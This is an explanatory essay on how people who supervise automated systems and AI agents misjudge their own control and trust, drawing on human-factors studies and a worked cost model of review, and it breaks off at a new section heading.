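# Perceived control and overtrust in people who supervise semi-autonomous systems

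## Control, trust and review in supervising an automated system

A semi-autonomous system normally acts or decides by itself, while a person, its supervisor, must watch it, approve what it does or take over from it. Pilots supervise autopilots, railway signallers supervise automatic route-setting, and programmers now supervise coding agents, programs that write and change software on request. This arrangement depends on the supervisor's checking, and researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have long looked for reasons why that checking falls short. Two possible reasons, which are easy to confuse, are overtrust, which means overestimating the system, and inflated perceived control, which means overestimating one's control over it.

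An invented example helps to distinguish these terms. A clerk in a benefits office works through a queue of claims for housing support. A computer system has already decided each claim, and the screen shows the proposed amount with a line of explanation. The clerk can approve the amount, open the claimant's file, change the figure or send the claim back. Most of the proposed amounts are right, but occasionally the system mistakes last year's payslip for this year's and produces a wrong amount that looks as plausible as any other. This is a silent fault, an error that sets off no alarm and fails no test, so only review can find it. Review is any checking of the system by its supervisor. The clerk can watch the run of decisions for something odd (monitoring) or check one decision against the file (verification). Reliance is the behaviour of accepting the system's decision, which for the clerk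 means approving the proposed amount unchanged.

### What the clerk can do

Actual control is the supervisor's ability to notice a fault, understand it and change the outcome in time. The clerk needs all three. Someone who sees that an amount is odd but cannot tell which payslip the system read does not understand the fault. Someone who works it out on Thursday, when the money went out on Wednesday, is too late to change the outcome. A "reject" button does not guarantee any of these abilities. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) likewise warn that a person may have a takeover button within reach and still lack effective control.

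*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on process plants with examples from the flight deck, makes the classic case that supervisors have less actual control than their job requires. Bainbridge wrote that designers automate because they regard the human operator as unreliable, then leave the operator whatever tasks they could not think how to automate. Those tasks are mostly monitoring the system and taking over when it fails.

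A supervisor's first difficulty is noticing that something has gone wrong. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a source where very little happened for more than about half an hour. Engineers therefore add alarms, but someone must still notice when an alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so that the trend becomes visible only after it can no longer be controlled.

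Understanding decays more slowly. People learn how a process behaves by running it, and knowledge they do not use becomes hard to retrieve. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a monitor who has to step in at once does not have that time. The person who takes over is out of practice and may have less skill than average, but needs more than average because something unusual has gone wrong.

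An automated system is used because it does the job better than the operator, yet the operator must judge whether it is doing the job well. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task, because no person can check in real time that a computer is following its rules if it takes more factors into account than a person can, and does so faster.

Not all of this applies to the clerk. The half-hour limit applies to people watching a display on which almost nothing happens, whereas the clerk gets a new claim every few minutes. The loss of knowledge fits better. Someone who worked out housing support by hand for ten years can recognise a wrong amount, but someone who joined the office after the system was introduced has had little chance to learn how. The argument that the task is impossible seems to hold only where the sole way to judge a decision is to make a better one. Often the clerk has an easier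 test, such as comparing the date on the payslip with the date of the claim, which doesn't require better judgement than the system's. Bainbridge leaves some room for this when she says that the operator can still judge the computer's decisions at a higher level, by asking whether they are acceptable. However, she supports her argument with examples and doesn't measure how often supervisors fail or what they believe they can do.

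### What the clerk believes

Perceived control is how much influence a person believes they have over a system or outcome. In *A Guide to Constructs of Control*, Skinner (1996) sorted more than 100 terms that psychologists have used for this and related ideas, and one of her two basic distinctions was between objective control, subjective control and experiences of control. *Control, Perceived*, an encyclopedia entry, divides the belief into contingency (whether the outcome can be controlled at all) and competence (whether the person has what it takes to control it). The clerk might believe that a wrong payment is easy to stop or recover (contingency) and that they will notice a wrong amount (competence), and may be right about one and wrong about the other. When perceived control exceeds actual control, the clerk has an illusion of control.

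Several neighbouring ideas sound similar, and researchers measure them with different instruments.

Locus of control is a person's general belief about what determines the events in their life. People with an internal locus believe that what happens to them depends on themselves, and people with an external locus attribute it to luck, fate or other people. Julian Rotter introduced the idea in the 1950s, according to Simply Psychology's *Locus of Control*. A person's locus of control need not match their perceived control over a particular system. For example, a clerk who supervises an automated system may believe that people make their own luck and still think that pressing the reject button has no effect.

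Self-confidence is the belief that one can do the task oneself or catch the system's errors. It is close to the competence half of perceived control, but it does not include the belief that catching an error would change anything. For example, a clerk may be sure of spotting the wrong payslip but also sure that head office will pay the claim anyway.

Sense of agency is the momentary feeling of having caused an event by one's own action, as when a clerk presses "approve" and the claim turns green. The feeling can be strong even if the claim would have gone through without the clerk doing anything.

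In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They distinguish this attitude from behaviour, using a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as circumstances allow. Reliance is a behaviour, and it also depends on workload and self-confidence. The clerk may trust the system but still open the file because a manager is watching, or distrust it but approve because forty claims are waiting. An experimenter who records only the approval therefore cannot tell whether the clerk trusts the system.

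In the same scheme, overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities. Lee and See treat it as poor calibration and describe two other faults. Trust has poor resolution when it changes only slightly across large differences in the system's capability. It has low specificity when a person trusts the system as a whole instead of function by function, or doesn't adjust that trust as conditions change. The clerk's trust might be about right on average but too low for salaried claimants, whose cases the system handles well, and too high for the self-employed.

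Trust and perceived control can rise together, as when a supervisor thinks "it rarely goes wrong, and if it does I will see it". They can also diverge, as when a supervisor thinks "it goes wrong all the time, but I can always put it right". Lee and Moray (1992), in *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems*, proposed an early model of a related pair, in which operators choose between manual and automatic control according to their trust in the automatic controller and their self-confidence in controlling the system by hand. That pair does not include perceived control over the operator and system together, so a result about trust or self-confidence cannot substitute for a result about perceived control.

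The worry about perceived control combines two claims: that people tend to overestimate their control, and that those who feel more in control review less. Neither implies the other. Supervisors might all overestimate their control to the same degree and differ in how much they review for other reasons. Or those who feel most in control might review least and be justified in doing so, because they can in fact correct errors. Researchers need to compare perceived control with actual control to test the first claim, and with the amount of review to test the second.

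### How researchers measure review

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study of programmers with a coding agent, distinguishes perceived oversight (what people say about their own checking), behavioural oversight (what they do) and effective oversight (whether they catch the error). The common measures of review cover behavioural or effective oversight, and each of them misses something.

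The simplest measure of checking is a count of the information that the supervisor opens before accepting a decision. A clerk who never opens the file has not checked the amount against it, but opening the file is weaker evidence that the clerk did. Bainbridge observed that making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. People can presumably open documents just as inattentively. The count also misses checking that needs no document, as when an experienced clerk sees at once that the amount is too high for a single tenant.

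Eye trackers record where a person looks and for how long, but not whether the person takes anything in. Dissanayake and colleagues found no gaze pattern that reliably separated the defects programmers fixed from the ones they missed.

Time spent on a decision is easy to record, and most office software already logs it. A long time may reflect careful review, confusion or a telephone call, while a short time may reflect carelessness or skill. People who find an error also usually repair it, which takes time, so a study that times the whole task will tend to find longer times where people caught the error, even if they checked no more carefully at the start.

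Response time to a fault is the usual measure in driving and process control, where a fault has a clear beginning. It runs from the start of the fault to the supervisor's first action, so it combines the time spent noticing, understanding and deciding. Supervisors who never respond have no response time, and if the analyst leaves them out, the average describes only people who noticed the fault.

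Overrides are the cases in which the supervisor rejects or changes what the system proposed. Organisations like to use the override rate because they already have it on file, but a very low rate does not by itself show that a supervisor is rubber-stamping. Suppose that the system is wrong in 2 claims out of 100 and that a careful check catches half of the errors. A clerk who checks every claim carefully and never rejects a correct amount will then reject about 1 claim in 100. Over a batch of 100 claims, there is a better than one-in-three chance that this clerk rejects nothing and has the same override record as a colleague who has not opened a single file. A high rate does not prove careful review either, because some overrides are mistakes, and a clerk who changes correct amounts at random will score as vigilant.

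Seeded errors give direct evidence of a supervisor's actual control. The researcher plants faults of a known kind and counts how many the supervisor catches. However, the count mixes how much people reviewed with how well they reviewed it. A novice who reads every line but lacks the knowledge to see the fault gets the same score as an expert who did not look. The result also depends heavily on the fault and the task. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a study of people supervising agents that operate a computer for them, person and agent together got one of nine attempts wrong on one task and ten of twelve wrong on another, excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors. Participants also changed their minds during the work about what counted as a correct result. Seeded errors suit work with a fixed right answer, such as calculating the sum due to a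 claimant, better than work in which supervisors are still deciding what they want.

A study that combines measures gives stronger evidence of overtrust. If a clerk approves the system's output within two seconds, without opening the file, and misses the planted error, there are few explanations other than overtrust.

### When review pays

None of these measures settles how much review there ought to be. A small model helps with that. It is an illustration, with made-up numbers, and not a finding about real supervisors. Review of a decision is worth its cost when

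p × d × L × (1 − r) > c

Here p is the chance that the decision is wrong, d the chance that review catches the error if there is one, L the loss the error causes, r the chance of undoing the error later, and c the cost of the review. The left side is the loss the supervisor can expect to prevent by checking now. It includes the factor (1 − r) because review prevents no loss from an error that someone would have corrected later anyway.

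Suppose the benefits system gets 2% of claims wrong (p = 0.02), a full check of the file catches half of these errors (d = 0.5), and no one recovers wrong payments (r = 0). If a wrong payment costs 1,000 and a check costs 5, the check saves 10 on average, so it is worth doing.

The clerk's beliefs can change how worthwhile the check seems, even if nothing else changes. A clerk who thinks that the office recovers four wrong payments in five (r = 0.8) expects the check to save 2 and considers it wasteful. A clerk who thinks that a full check catches nine errors in ten (d = 0.9) expects it to save 18 and considers it more worthwhile than it is. Both clerks overestimate their control. Felt control can therefore discourage review when people believe that errors can be reversed, and encourage it when they believe that they are good at catching errors.

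That result is a problem for any questionnaire that asks how much control people feel in general, because the answer may combine both beliefs. A clerk who held both would expect a saving of 3.6 and skip the check, so in this example the belief in reversibility outweighs the other. If the clerk were less wrong about recovery, they would do the check. A clerk who judges d correctly will see no point in checking if they believe r is 0.5, whereas one who puts d at 0.9 will keep checking until they believe r is above about 0.72.

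So far the clerk has had one kind of check to consider, but in practice the clerk can also glance at the proposed amount and the line of explanation without opening the file. Suppose a glance takes 1 unit of effort, and the clerk believes it catches 45% of errors when it actually catches 10%.

| Kind of review | Expected saving per claim | Cost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full check, true values | 10 | 5 | +5 |
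| Full check, clerk believes r = 0.8 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Full check, clerk believes d = 0.9 | 18 | 5 | +13 |
| Glance, clerk believes d = 0.45 | 9 | 1 | +8 |
| Glance, true d = 0.10 | 2 | 1 | +1 |

A clerk who correctly values the full check at +5 will still choose the glance if they believe it is worth +8. Of the 20 errors in every thousand claims, the clerk expects to catch 9 by glancing but catches only 2, while full checks would have caught 10. The clerk's mistake is to put too much confidence in the glance. A researcher who asked only whether the clerk looks at every claim would miss this, because the clerk could truthfully say yes.

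Trust affects a different part of the model, p, because someone who overtrusts the system believes that errors are rarer than they are. If the clerk believes p is 0.005, the full check seems to save 2.5, which is less than the 5 it takes. Overtrust gives a more definite prediction than perceived control does because it always pushes towards less review if nothing else changes.

The model seems to include the factors that people weigh, although they don't calculate them explicitly. Regular users of generative AI told Dissanayake and colleagues in interviews that they adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the system. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* found the existing ways of reviewing an agent's work verbose and cumbersome, which corresponds to a high c. But the model leaves out a good deal, including the clerk's boredom,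 the risk of changing a correct amount, and the fact that the claimant bears much of L while the clerk bears all of c.

### Little review and too little review

If the system improves until it is wrong in only 0.5% of claims, the full check saves 2.5 but still costs 5, and the clerk is right to drop it. Bainbridge wrote that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. She meant this as a failing, but in the benefits office it might be good sense. In a chemical plant it may well be a failing, because the loss L can be enormous. If the loss in the example rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the check saves 25 and costs 5, so it is worth doing again even at the lower error rate.

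One reason to keep checking a few claims, even where the inequality weighs against it, is that the clerk knows the error rate is low only because someone has been checking. If nobody opens a file any more and a software update quadruples the error rate, the silent faults go unnoticed and the clerk keeps acting on an outdated figure. Fully checking one claim in twenty costs 0.25 per claim and keeps that figure roughly accurate. The inequality leaves out this benefit because it treats each decision alone.

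Complacency usually means reviewing too little, judged against some standard of how much review is needed. In their influential literature review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that definitions of complacency share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, monitors it less often than some standard or optimum requires, and the shortfall has an observable effect on performance. They also describe automation bias, the habit of using a system's output in place of one's own search for information. It leads to errors of omission, when a clerk misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, when the clerk follows a wrong recommendation although the file contradicts it.

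Parasuraman and Manzey regard complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects in which attention is central. Complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for the supervisor's attention. They found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. If they are right, supervisors' beliefs only partly explain how much they review. A clerk with a telephone to answer and a quota to meet may review very little while feeling hardly any control, and such cases would make a correlation between felt control and review harder to detect.

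The standard for how much people should check can be set in several ways, none of them quite satisfactory. An office can require clerks to open every file, but that may be more checking than the errors justify. A researcher can calculate the optimum, as in the model, but only where p and d are known, which in practice means in the laboratory. A researcher can also compare how much people check a reliable system and an unreliable one. This shows that people check less when the system is reliable, which is sensible, but not whether they check too little.

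Missing an error does not prove that a supervisor was complacent either. Neville Moray, Lee's co-author on the 1992 paper, raised this objection in the early 2000s to experiments that had inferred complacency from missed faults. He argued that a supervisor who samples the system at the best possible rate will still miss some of them. In the example, the clerk who fully checks every claim misses 10 errors in a thousand and is not complacent. The clerk who glances at every claim misses 18. An auditor who has only those two totals can see that the glancing clerk did worse, but needs to know what each clerk looked at to tell whether the cause was too little review or too little skill.

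## Experiments on whether people overestimate their control

The psychologist Ellen Langer coined the term "illusion of control" in 1975, in a set of experiments on games of chance. In the best known, some people chose their own lottery ticket and others were assigned one. Those who chose were more reluctant to sell or exchange their tickets, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. Langer thought that people mistake chance for skill when a game has features normally found in games of skill, such as choice, competition, familiarity and personal involvement.

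In another experiment from the same period, people guessed the results of thirty coin tosses and received feedback rigged so that everyone appeared to be right exactly half the time. Those whose correct guesses came early overestimated their total and expected to do better in later games. Forty per cent thought that practice would improve their guessing. Supervisors could make a similar mistake about a system if their first few interventions happened to go well.

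### Choice and lottery tickets

People may refuse to sell a lottery ticket even if they don't believe it is more likely to win than another. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, point out that Langer's tickets carried football players, letters or symbols, so people who chose their tickets may have liked them more. These people may also have expected to feel worse if they gave up a ticket they had picked and it then won.

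A subtler problem arises when some people already believe, despite the instructions, that one ticket is luckier than the rest. Suppose there are three tickets and a quarter of the participants favour the middle one. If everyone chooses, all of these people take the middle ticket, so 25% of the group hold a ticket they consider luckier. If the experimenter deals the tickets at random, only a third of these people get the middle ticket, or about 8% of the group. The choosers will therefore be more optimistic on average, even though choosing didn't change what anyone believed about the tickets.

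Klusowski and colleagues ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants to test whether the act of choosing in itself makes people feel more likely to get what they want. In one, people either chose three numbers from one to six or received three at random, then rated their chance of winning on a nine-point scale. The averages were 5.49 for choosers and 5.45 for the others. In another, people could bet any part of a 50-cent bonus on their number, and both groups bet 21 cents on average. The result was much the same when the odds were hard to work out or unknown, and when the prize was a chocolate of unknown flavour. People felt more likely to get what they wanted when choosing really improved their chances. In the rare cases where choosing among identical options seemed to raise confidence, it was because people already believed the options differed.

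These experiments seriously weaken the claim that having a choice is enough to create an illusion of control. They provide less evidence about people who act repeatedly and watch the results, which is closer to what a supervisor does.

### Buttons and lights

Psychologists can study repeated action with a task in which they set the amount of actual control themselves. In a version that Herbert Jenkins and William Ward published in 1965, people pressed one of two buttons and tried to control which of two lights came on, one marked "Score" and the other "No Score". Participants knew that their presses might have no effect. Their actual control can be written as

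control = P(Score after button A) − P(Score after button B)

If "Score" lights up after 80% of presses on A and 20% of presses on B, the difference between the two rates is 0.6 and the choice of button matters a great deal. If it lights up after 80% of presses on either button, the difference is zero. Participants' estimates of their control were unrelated to this difference and depended instead on how often "Score" lit up. People confidently reported some control even when their choice of button had no effect.

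Supervising a reliable automated system resembles the experiment in which "Score" lights up whichever button people press. For example, a benefits clerk might approve 100 claims and see 98 correct payments, all of which would have been correct without the clerk. To learn how much the approvals contribute, the clerk would have to compare claims they checked with claims they didn't, and few jobs offer that comparison. If the analogy holds, a more reliable system will give its supervisor a stronger impression of control. It may not hold, because the clerk knows that the computer calculated the amount, whereas the people pressing buttons had no similar alternative explanation for their success.

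### Underestimating high control

Experiments in which people have no control can only show overestimation, because nobody can believe they have less than none. Collins (2016) uses this point in the blog post *The illusion of the illusion of control* to introduce experiments by Francesca Gino, Zachariah Sharek and Don Moore from 2011. Participants clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen, and the experimenters varied how often a click worked. People whose clicks worked 0% or 15% of the time overestimated their control, while those whose clicks worked 85% of the time underestimated it. Only those whose clicks always worked judged their control accurately.

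Imperfect information is enough to produce most of this pattern. Suppose a person starts with a guess of 50%, sees a limited and confusing sample of clicks, and then forms an estimate that weights the evidence at 0.6 and the starting guess at 0.4. These weights are invented, but any weights between 0 and 1 give the same pattern.

| Actual control | Average estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | +20 |
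| 15% | 29% | +14 |
| 85% | 71% | −14 |
| 100% | 80% | −20 |

The people in this example sensibly lean on a middling guess because their evidence is poor, not because they want to feel powerful or confuse luck with skill. The last row doesn't match the experiment, where people with full control judged it correctly. Their evidence was probably no longer confusing, since a single failed click would have shown that they lacked full control, and every click worked.

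The direction of the error also depends on the starting guess. Someone who starts from 90%, perhaps because they were taught in training that the operator is always in charge, would estimate their control at 87% when it is actually 85%, and at 54% when it is actually 30%. People with imperfect information therefore underestimate high levels of control only if they start with modest expectations.

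The example suggests that supervisors with the least control are the most likely to overestimate it. With the original weights, a new clerk who would catch 10% of wrong amounts expects to catch 26%, while an experienced clerk who would catch 90% expects to catch 74%. A general warning that people have less control than they think would help the new clerk but mislead the experienced one, who may already be skipping a check that works.

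The error is larger when people get no signal that they missed a fault. A person who clicks the mouse sees at once whether the screen has changed, but a clerk who misses a wrong amount usually doesn't find out, so the clerk should rely even more on the starting guess. If the weight on evidence falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the new clerk's estimate rises from 26% to 42%, although their ability to catch errors has not changed.

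### Tools and settings that make people feel in control

Fred Davis and Jeffrey Kottemann extended the question to software in experiments published in 1994. Participants planned production in a simulated business, some of them with a what-if tool, which calculates the likely result of a plan before the user commits to it. The tool did not improve their plans, but its users thought it did. The illusion of control is a plausible explanation, because trying one plan after another feels like skilled work. However, participants reported how useful they thought the tool was and how well they thought they had done, not how much influence they thought they had over the outcome.

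In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) ran an interview study and an online study in which they gave people settings that were supposed to adjust a social media feed. People were more satisfied with the feed when they had the settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed did not behave as they expected, they often blamed themselves. This would be a problem in a supervisor, who ought to report a faulty control.

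The effect on satisfaction was much smaller in a later, larger experiment. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) recruited 762 people from a representative panel of American adults and showed them a Twitter feed. Some had a slider that controlled the popularity of posts, some had a slider that actually put the posts in random order, and some had no slider. The random slider raised satisfaction only slightly, and a follow-up with 123 Twitter users found the same small effect.

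Hsu and colleagues also tested why people might like a useless slider. They might expect it to improve the feed, enjoy clicking, like having an option even if they never use it, or find a shuffled feed more interesting. Satisfaction rose only among people who moved the slider, which fits the first explanation and counts against the third. A supervisor who never touches the override button may therefore find little reassurance in having it. But no feed is objectively correct, and people can be pleased with a feed without believing they control it, so both experiments are rather indirect evidence about perceived control.

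*Automation's Not Perfect But Neither Are We* (2023) deals more directly with control, in the context of automated driving. It combines an online study of 99 people with a short experiment on 21, and its results suggest that both the illusion of control and automation bias can occur in automated cars. People felt more in control when they received more information about what the vehicle was doing and when that information had a more human form.

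Some of the added feeling of control may be justified, because a driver who knows that the car is about to change lanes is better placed to notice a mistake and take over. The human form is a clearer case of illusion, since a friendlier message gives the driver no more information about the road. If the effect is real, the line of explanation next to the clerk's proposed amount could make the clerk feel more in control even when it is too vague to help the clerk spot an error. The samples are small, though, and the paper appeared as work in progress, so it is better evidence that the effect can happen than of how large it is.

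### Automation that makes people feel less in control

Other experiments point the opposite way. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, measured the sense of agency in a simple flight simulator. The 13 participants worked at the French aerospace laboratory but had no particular expertise in flying. They followed an aircraft along a planned route, and when another aircraft appeared in the way, either the participant or the automation had to change the heading.

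The task had three steps: deciding on a new heading, entering it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to carry it out. At the lowest level of automation, the participant did all three. At the second level the computer chose the heading, and at the third it also entered the heading, so the participant only pressed the button. At the highest level, the computer did everything while the participant watched. A message then showed whether the conflict had been resolved.

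After each set of nine trials, participants rated on a scale from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. The ratings fell with every step towards full automation. Berberian and colleagues also used an indirect measure called intentional binding. People tend to perceive the gap between their own deliberate action and its effect as shorter than it is, so a longer perceived gap suggests a weaker sense of agency. Participants estimated the time between the command and the message, and their estimates grew longer as automation increased, except at the shortest delay of three quarters of a second.

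At the highest level, participants timed the gap from a light and a sound instead of their own button press, which could have changed their estimates for reasons unrelated to agency. This does not explain why estimates also differed among the lower three levels, where everyone pressed the same button. The work people did before pressing it seems to have affected how responsible they felt for the result.

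Participants' sense of control therefore tracked their actual control. This is only partly reassuring, because the experiment made their actual control easy to judge. Participants tried all four levels one after another and could tell which steps they had performed. They also rated whether they had caused a manoeuvre, but were not asked whether they could have caught a bad one.

A person with a weaker sense of agency can still have an illusion of control. After a morning of pressing "approve", a benefits clerk may correctly feel that the computer decides the claims but wrongly believe that they would notice any serious error.

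People who watch software agents have also complained of losing control. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied 22 people on web pages with manipulative designs, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. Each person did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites on a person's behalf. Participants wanted to delegate routine steps but make important choices themselves, and they were frustrated when the agent picked one of several reasonable options without asking. One participant did not want the agent's help with shopping "because it's my money".

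Tang and colleagues conclude from interviews that overseeing the agent reduced people's sense of control. They did not measure perceived control on a scale, so the size of the reduction is unknown. The participants watched a recording of the agent. They could pause it, let it run or skip the task, but they could not steer it, so their sense of having less control was accurate.

Their results were nevertheless mostly better than when they worked alone. On ten of the sixteen manipulative designs, a larger share of people avoided the trap when overseeing the agent. With the ticked box, for example, the share rose from 33% to 80%. On four designs everyone avoided the trap either way, and on two people did worse with the agent. People often stopped the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, and so escaped traps they had not spotted. Feeling less in control may have made them more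 careful, but the improvement could equally have come from the agent, which had been chosen for its caution and sometimes asked for confirmation itself.

### Programmers with a coding agent

*Looks Fine to Me*, a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, comes closer than the work with simulated flights and recorded agents to showing what supervisors believe when they can fully inspect and correct a system's work. Its 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. They could read and edit the agent's code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions.

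Participants completed two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one with a silent fault and one with a visible failure, in an order that varied between participants. Participants had to run automatic checks on the code and could submit it only once it passed. Solutions with silent faults passed these checks, while those with visible failures did not and had a comment explaining what was wrong. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had done.

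One task asked for a program to add up a gym member's charges and subtract any refunds. The agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example in the instructions or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the error. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see it immediately, because the total should have been zero.

| What participants did about silent faults | Round one (36 tasks) | Round two (35 tasks) |
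|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 33 | 32 |
| Tested something relevant to the requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the fault | 11 | 19 |
| Resolved the fault | 10 | 18 |

The last row includes two faults that participants resolved without a targeted test. Almost everyone did some extra checking in both rounds, so few of the missed faults came from people who had done none. In 23 of the 71 tasks, the extra checking was too general to help, as when a participant asked the agent to check its own code. In five, participants produced evidence that exposed the fault but did not see what it meant.

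The improvement in round two came from better checks and better reading of the results, since people did not check more often. Some of it may have come from suspicion, as one participant who failed a task in the first round thought the questions might contain a trap and tested more thoroughly afterwards. Supervisors at work rarely find out so quickly that they have missed a fault.

#### Confidence after a missed fault

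After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. They gave a rating of 4 or 5 for 34 (79%) of the 43 missed faults that had a rating. Average confidence on tasks with a silent fault was 4.17 in round one and 4.09 in round two, so seeing their first results hardly changed participants' confidence.

Two features of the design make it unclear whether these figures show overconfidence. First, people handed in their code when they were satisfied with it, and those who had doubts presumably kept working, so ratings given just after that decision were likely to be high. Second, participants rated all their solutions without knowing which tasks contained a silent fault. If they repaired every visible failure, about 80% of their solutions were correct (171 of 214 tasks). A rating of 4 out of 5 is not obviously too high for that success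 rate, although a five-point scale cannot be read as a probability.

Participants' confidence varied little with their success. In round one it averaged 4.30 when they had resolved the silent fault and 4.12 when they had missed it, and in round two the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. Participants resolved the fault in 75% of attempts at one task and in 8% at another, but average confidence for the six tasks stayed between 3.83 and 4.50. Lee and See would call this poor resolution if it were a rating of trust. Participants' confidence may have been about right for their work as a whole, but it gave them almost no help in deciding which code to check again.

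The study measured participants' confidence and how thorough they felt they had been, but not their perceived control. A participant might be confident because the agent seemed competent, because the automatic checks had passed, or because they believed they would have noticed a mistake. Only the last reason is close to perceived control, and a single confidence rating does not separate it from the others.

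#### Time, thoroughness and experience

Participants spent 10.8 minutes, including repairs, on tasks where they recognised the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They also spent a larger share of the task without typing when they resolved the fault (62% against 43%), which is consistent with careful reading or thinking. Both time measures separated success from failure far better than confidence did, but neither proves that working more slowly improves detection.

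Dissanayake and colleagues found ratings of thoroughness more informative than ratings of confidence, but only when comparing the same person's ratings across tasks. People rated themselves as more thorough on tasks where they had spent longer than usual or run the code more often than usual, though the correlations were modest (0.26 and 0.16, respectively). There was no reliable relationship when different people were compared, so a participant who generally gave high ratings had not necessarily checked more than one who gave low ratings, possibly because they used the rating scale differently.

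Sixteen participants resolved one silent fault and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. This might mean that people know when they have checked well, but they gave the rating after the task, and someone who has just found a fault has good reason to conclude that they were thorough.

Beginners resolved 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Less skilled programmers were not correspondingly less confident, roughly as one would expect if people with little control lack the information to recognize it. People who often delegated long tasks to an AI agent were not detectably better at catching its faults than people who seldom did.

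#### After a visible failure

A visible failure might remind people that the agent can be wrong. Participants resolved 12 of the 24 silent faults (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. The difference remained after adjustment for task difficulty, and Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that renewed attention may fade after a single success.

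The second figure comes from only six people, and the paper calls the result suggestive. Participants resolved 39% of the silent faults that came before any visible failure in the same round, so if a failure gave them only a temporary boost, their performance should have dropped back to about 39%. A drop to 9% would mean that a failure followed by a success left people worse at detecting faults than they had been at the start. That could happen if, for instance, a repaired failure convinced them that they had dealt with the agent's one mistake, but with so few people, chance is at least as likely an explanation.

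### When people overestimate their control

Overestimation is clearest in experiments where people have little actual control, things usually go well anyway, and nothing shows people what would have happened if they hadn't acted. The button-and-light tasks meet all three conditions. Silent faults in otherwise good work nearly meet them, and in the coding study, people who missed the fault had high confidence.

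Overestimation is weak or absent when people can easily see what their action contributes. Participants in the flight simulator knew which steps the computer had taken, and their sense of agency fell accordingly. People who chose a lottery ticket mostly accepted that their choice had not improved their chances. People who have a lot of control, but not complete control, may even underestimate it.

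People can judge one kind of control accurately and overestimate another in the same job. When a clerk rejects a claim and sees the payment stop, they quickly learn that the reject button works. They get no such feedback when they approve a wrong amount, so they can overestimate for years how likely they are to notice one.

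## Locus of control, self-confidence and how closely people supervise

If feeling in control makes supervisors careless, the people who feel most in control should check least. To test this directly, researchers could ask supervisors how much control they feel over a particular system and then record how much they review it. Researchers have often used existing personality questionnaires instead, some of which measure locus of control and others confidence in one's own ability.

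### The questionnaires

Rotter's 1966 scale is the most widely used measure of locus of control. It has 23 scored pairs of statements and six unscored pairs, and people choose the statement in each pair that they believe more. One pair offers bad luck and people's own mistakes as explanations for misfortune. The score is the number of external choices, so a high score means an external locus. Rotter reported an internal consistency of about 0.7. Internal consistency measures how well a person's answers to different items agree, and its maximum is 1.

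Hanna Levenson later argued that "external" lumps together different beliefs, because someone can think that powerful people run their life without thinking that luck does. She wrote separate scales for internal control, powerful others and chance, each with eight statements that people rate from strong disagreement to strong agreement. A high score on a scale means a strong belief in that source of control. *Can I Get a Second Opinion?* (Hass, 2019), a dissertation on trust in automation, reproduces all 24 statements. Three of them attribute car accidents to one's own driving, the other driver and luck, respectively. Internal consistency is roughly 0.64 for the internal scale and close to 0.8 for the other two.

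Levenson seems to have been right to separate internal from external control. In the first of two studies by Hass, 349 students' internal scores had almost no correlation with their scores for powerful others (0.07) or chance (−0.07), although the two external scales correlated with each other at 0.67. Many people evidently believe that both their own actions and luck matter, which a single scale from internal to external cannot record.

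In Patricia Duttweiler's Internal Control Index of 1984, people rate 28 statements about their own behaviour from "rarely" to "usually". Its internal consistency was 0.85 in a sample of 133 students. A high score means an internal locus, the reverse of Rotter's scoring, so "high locus of control" can mean opposite things in different papers.

Other scales measure perceived control in particular areas of life. Paul Spector's 1988 work scale includes the statement that a job is what you make of it, and the scale's internal consistency is usually around 0.8. On a traffic scale from 2005, drivers rate possible causes of an accident, including their own errors, other drivers and fate. A German scale from 1999 measures how strongly people believe they can solve technical problems themselves.

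A person's locus of control may differ from how much control they feel they have over a particular machine, and none of Levenson's statements mentions automation. Rotter thought that general beliefs guide people mainly in unfamiliar or ambiguous situations, and that people gradually come to rely more on their experience of a particular situation.

### Drivers and a failed cruise control

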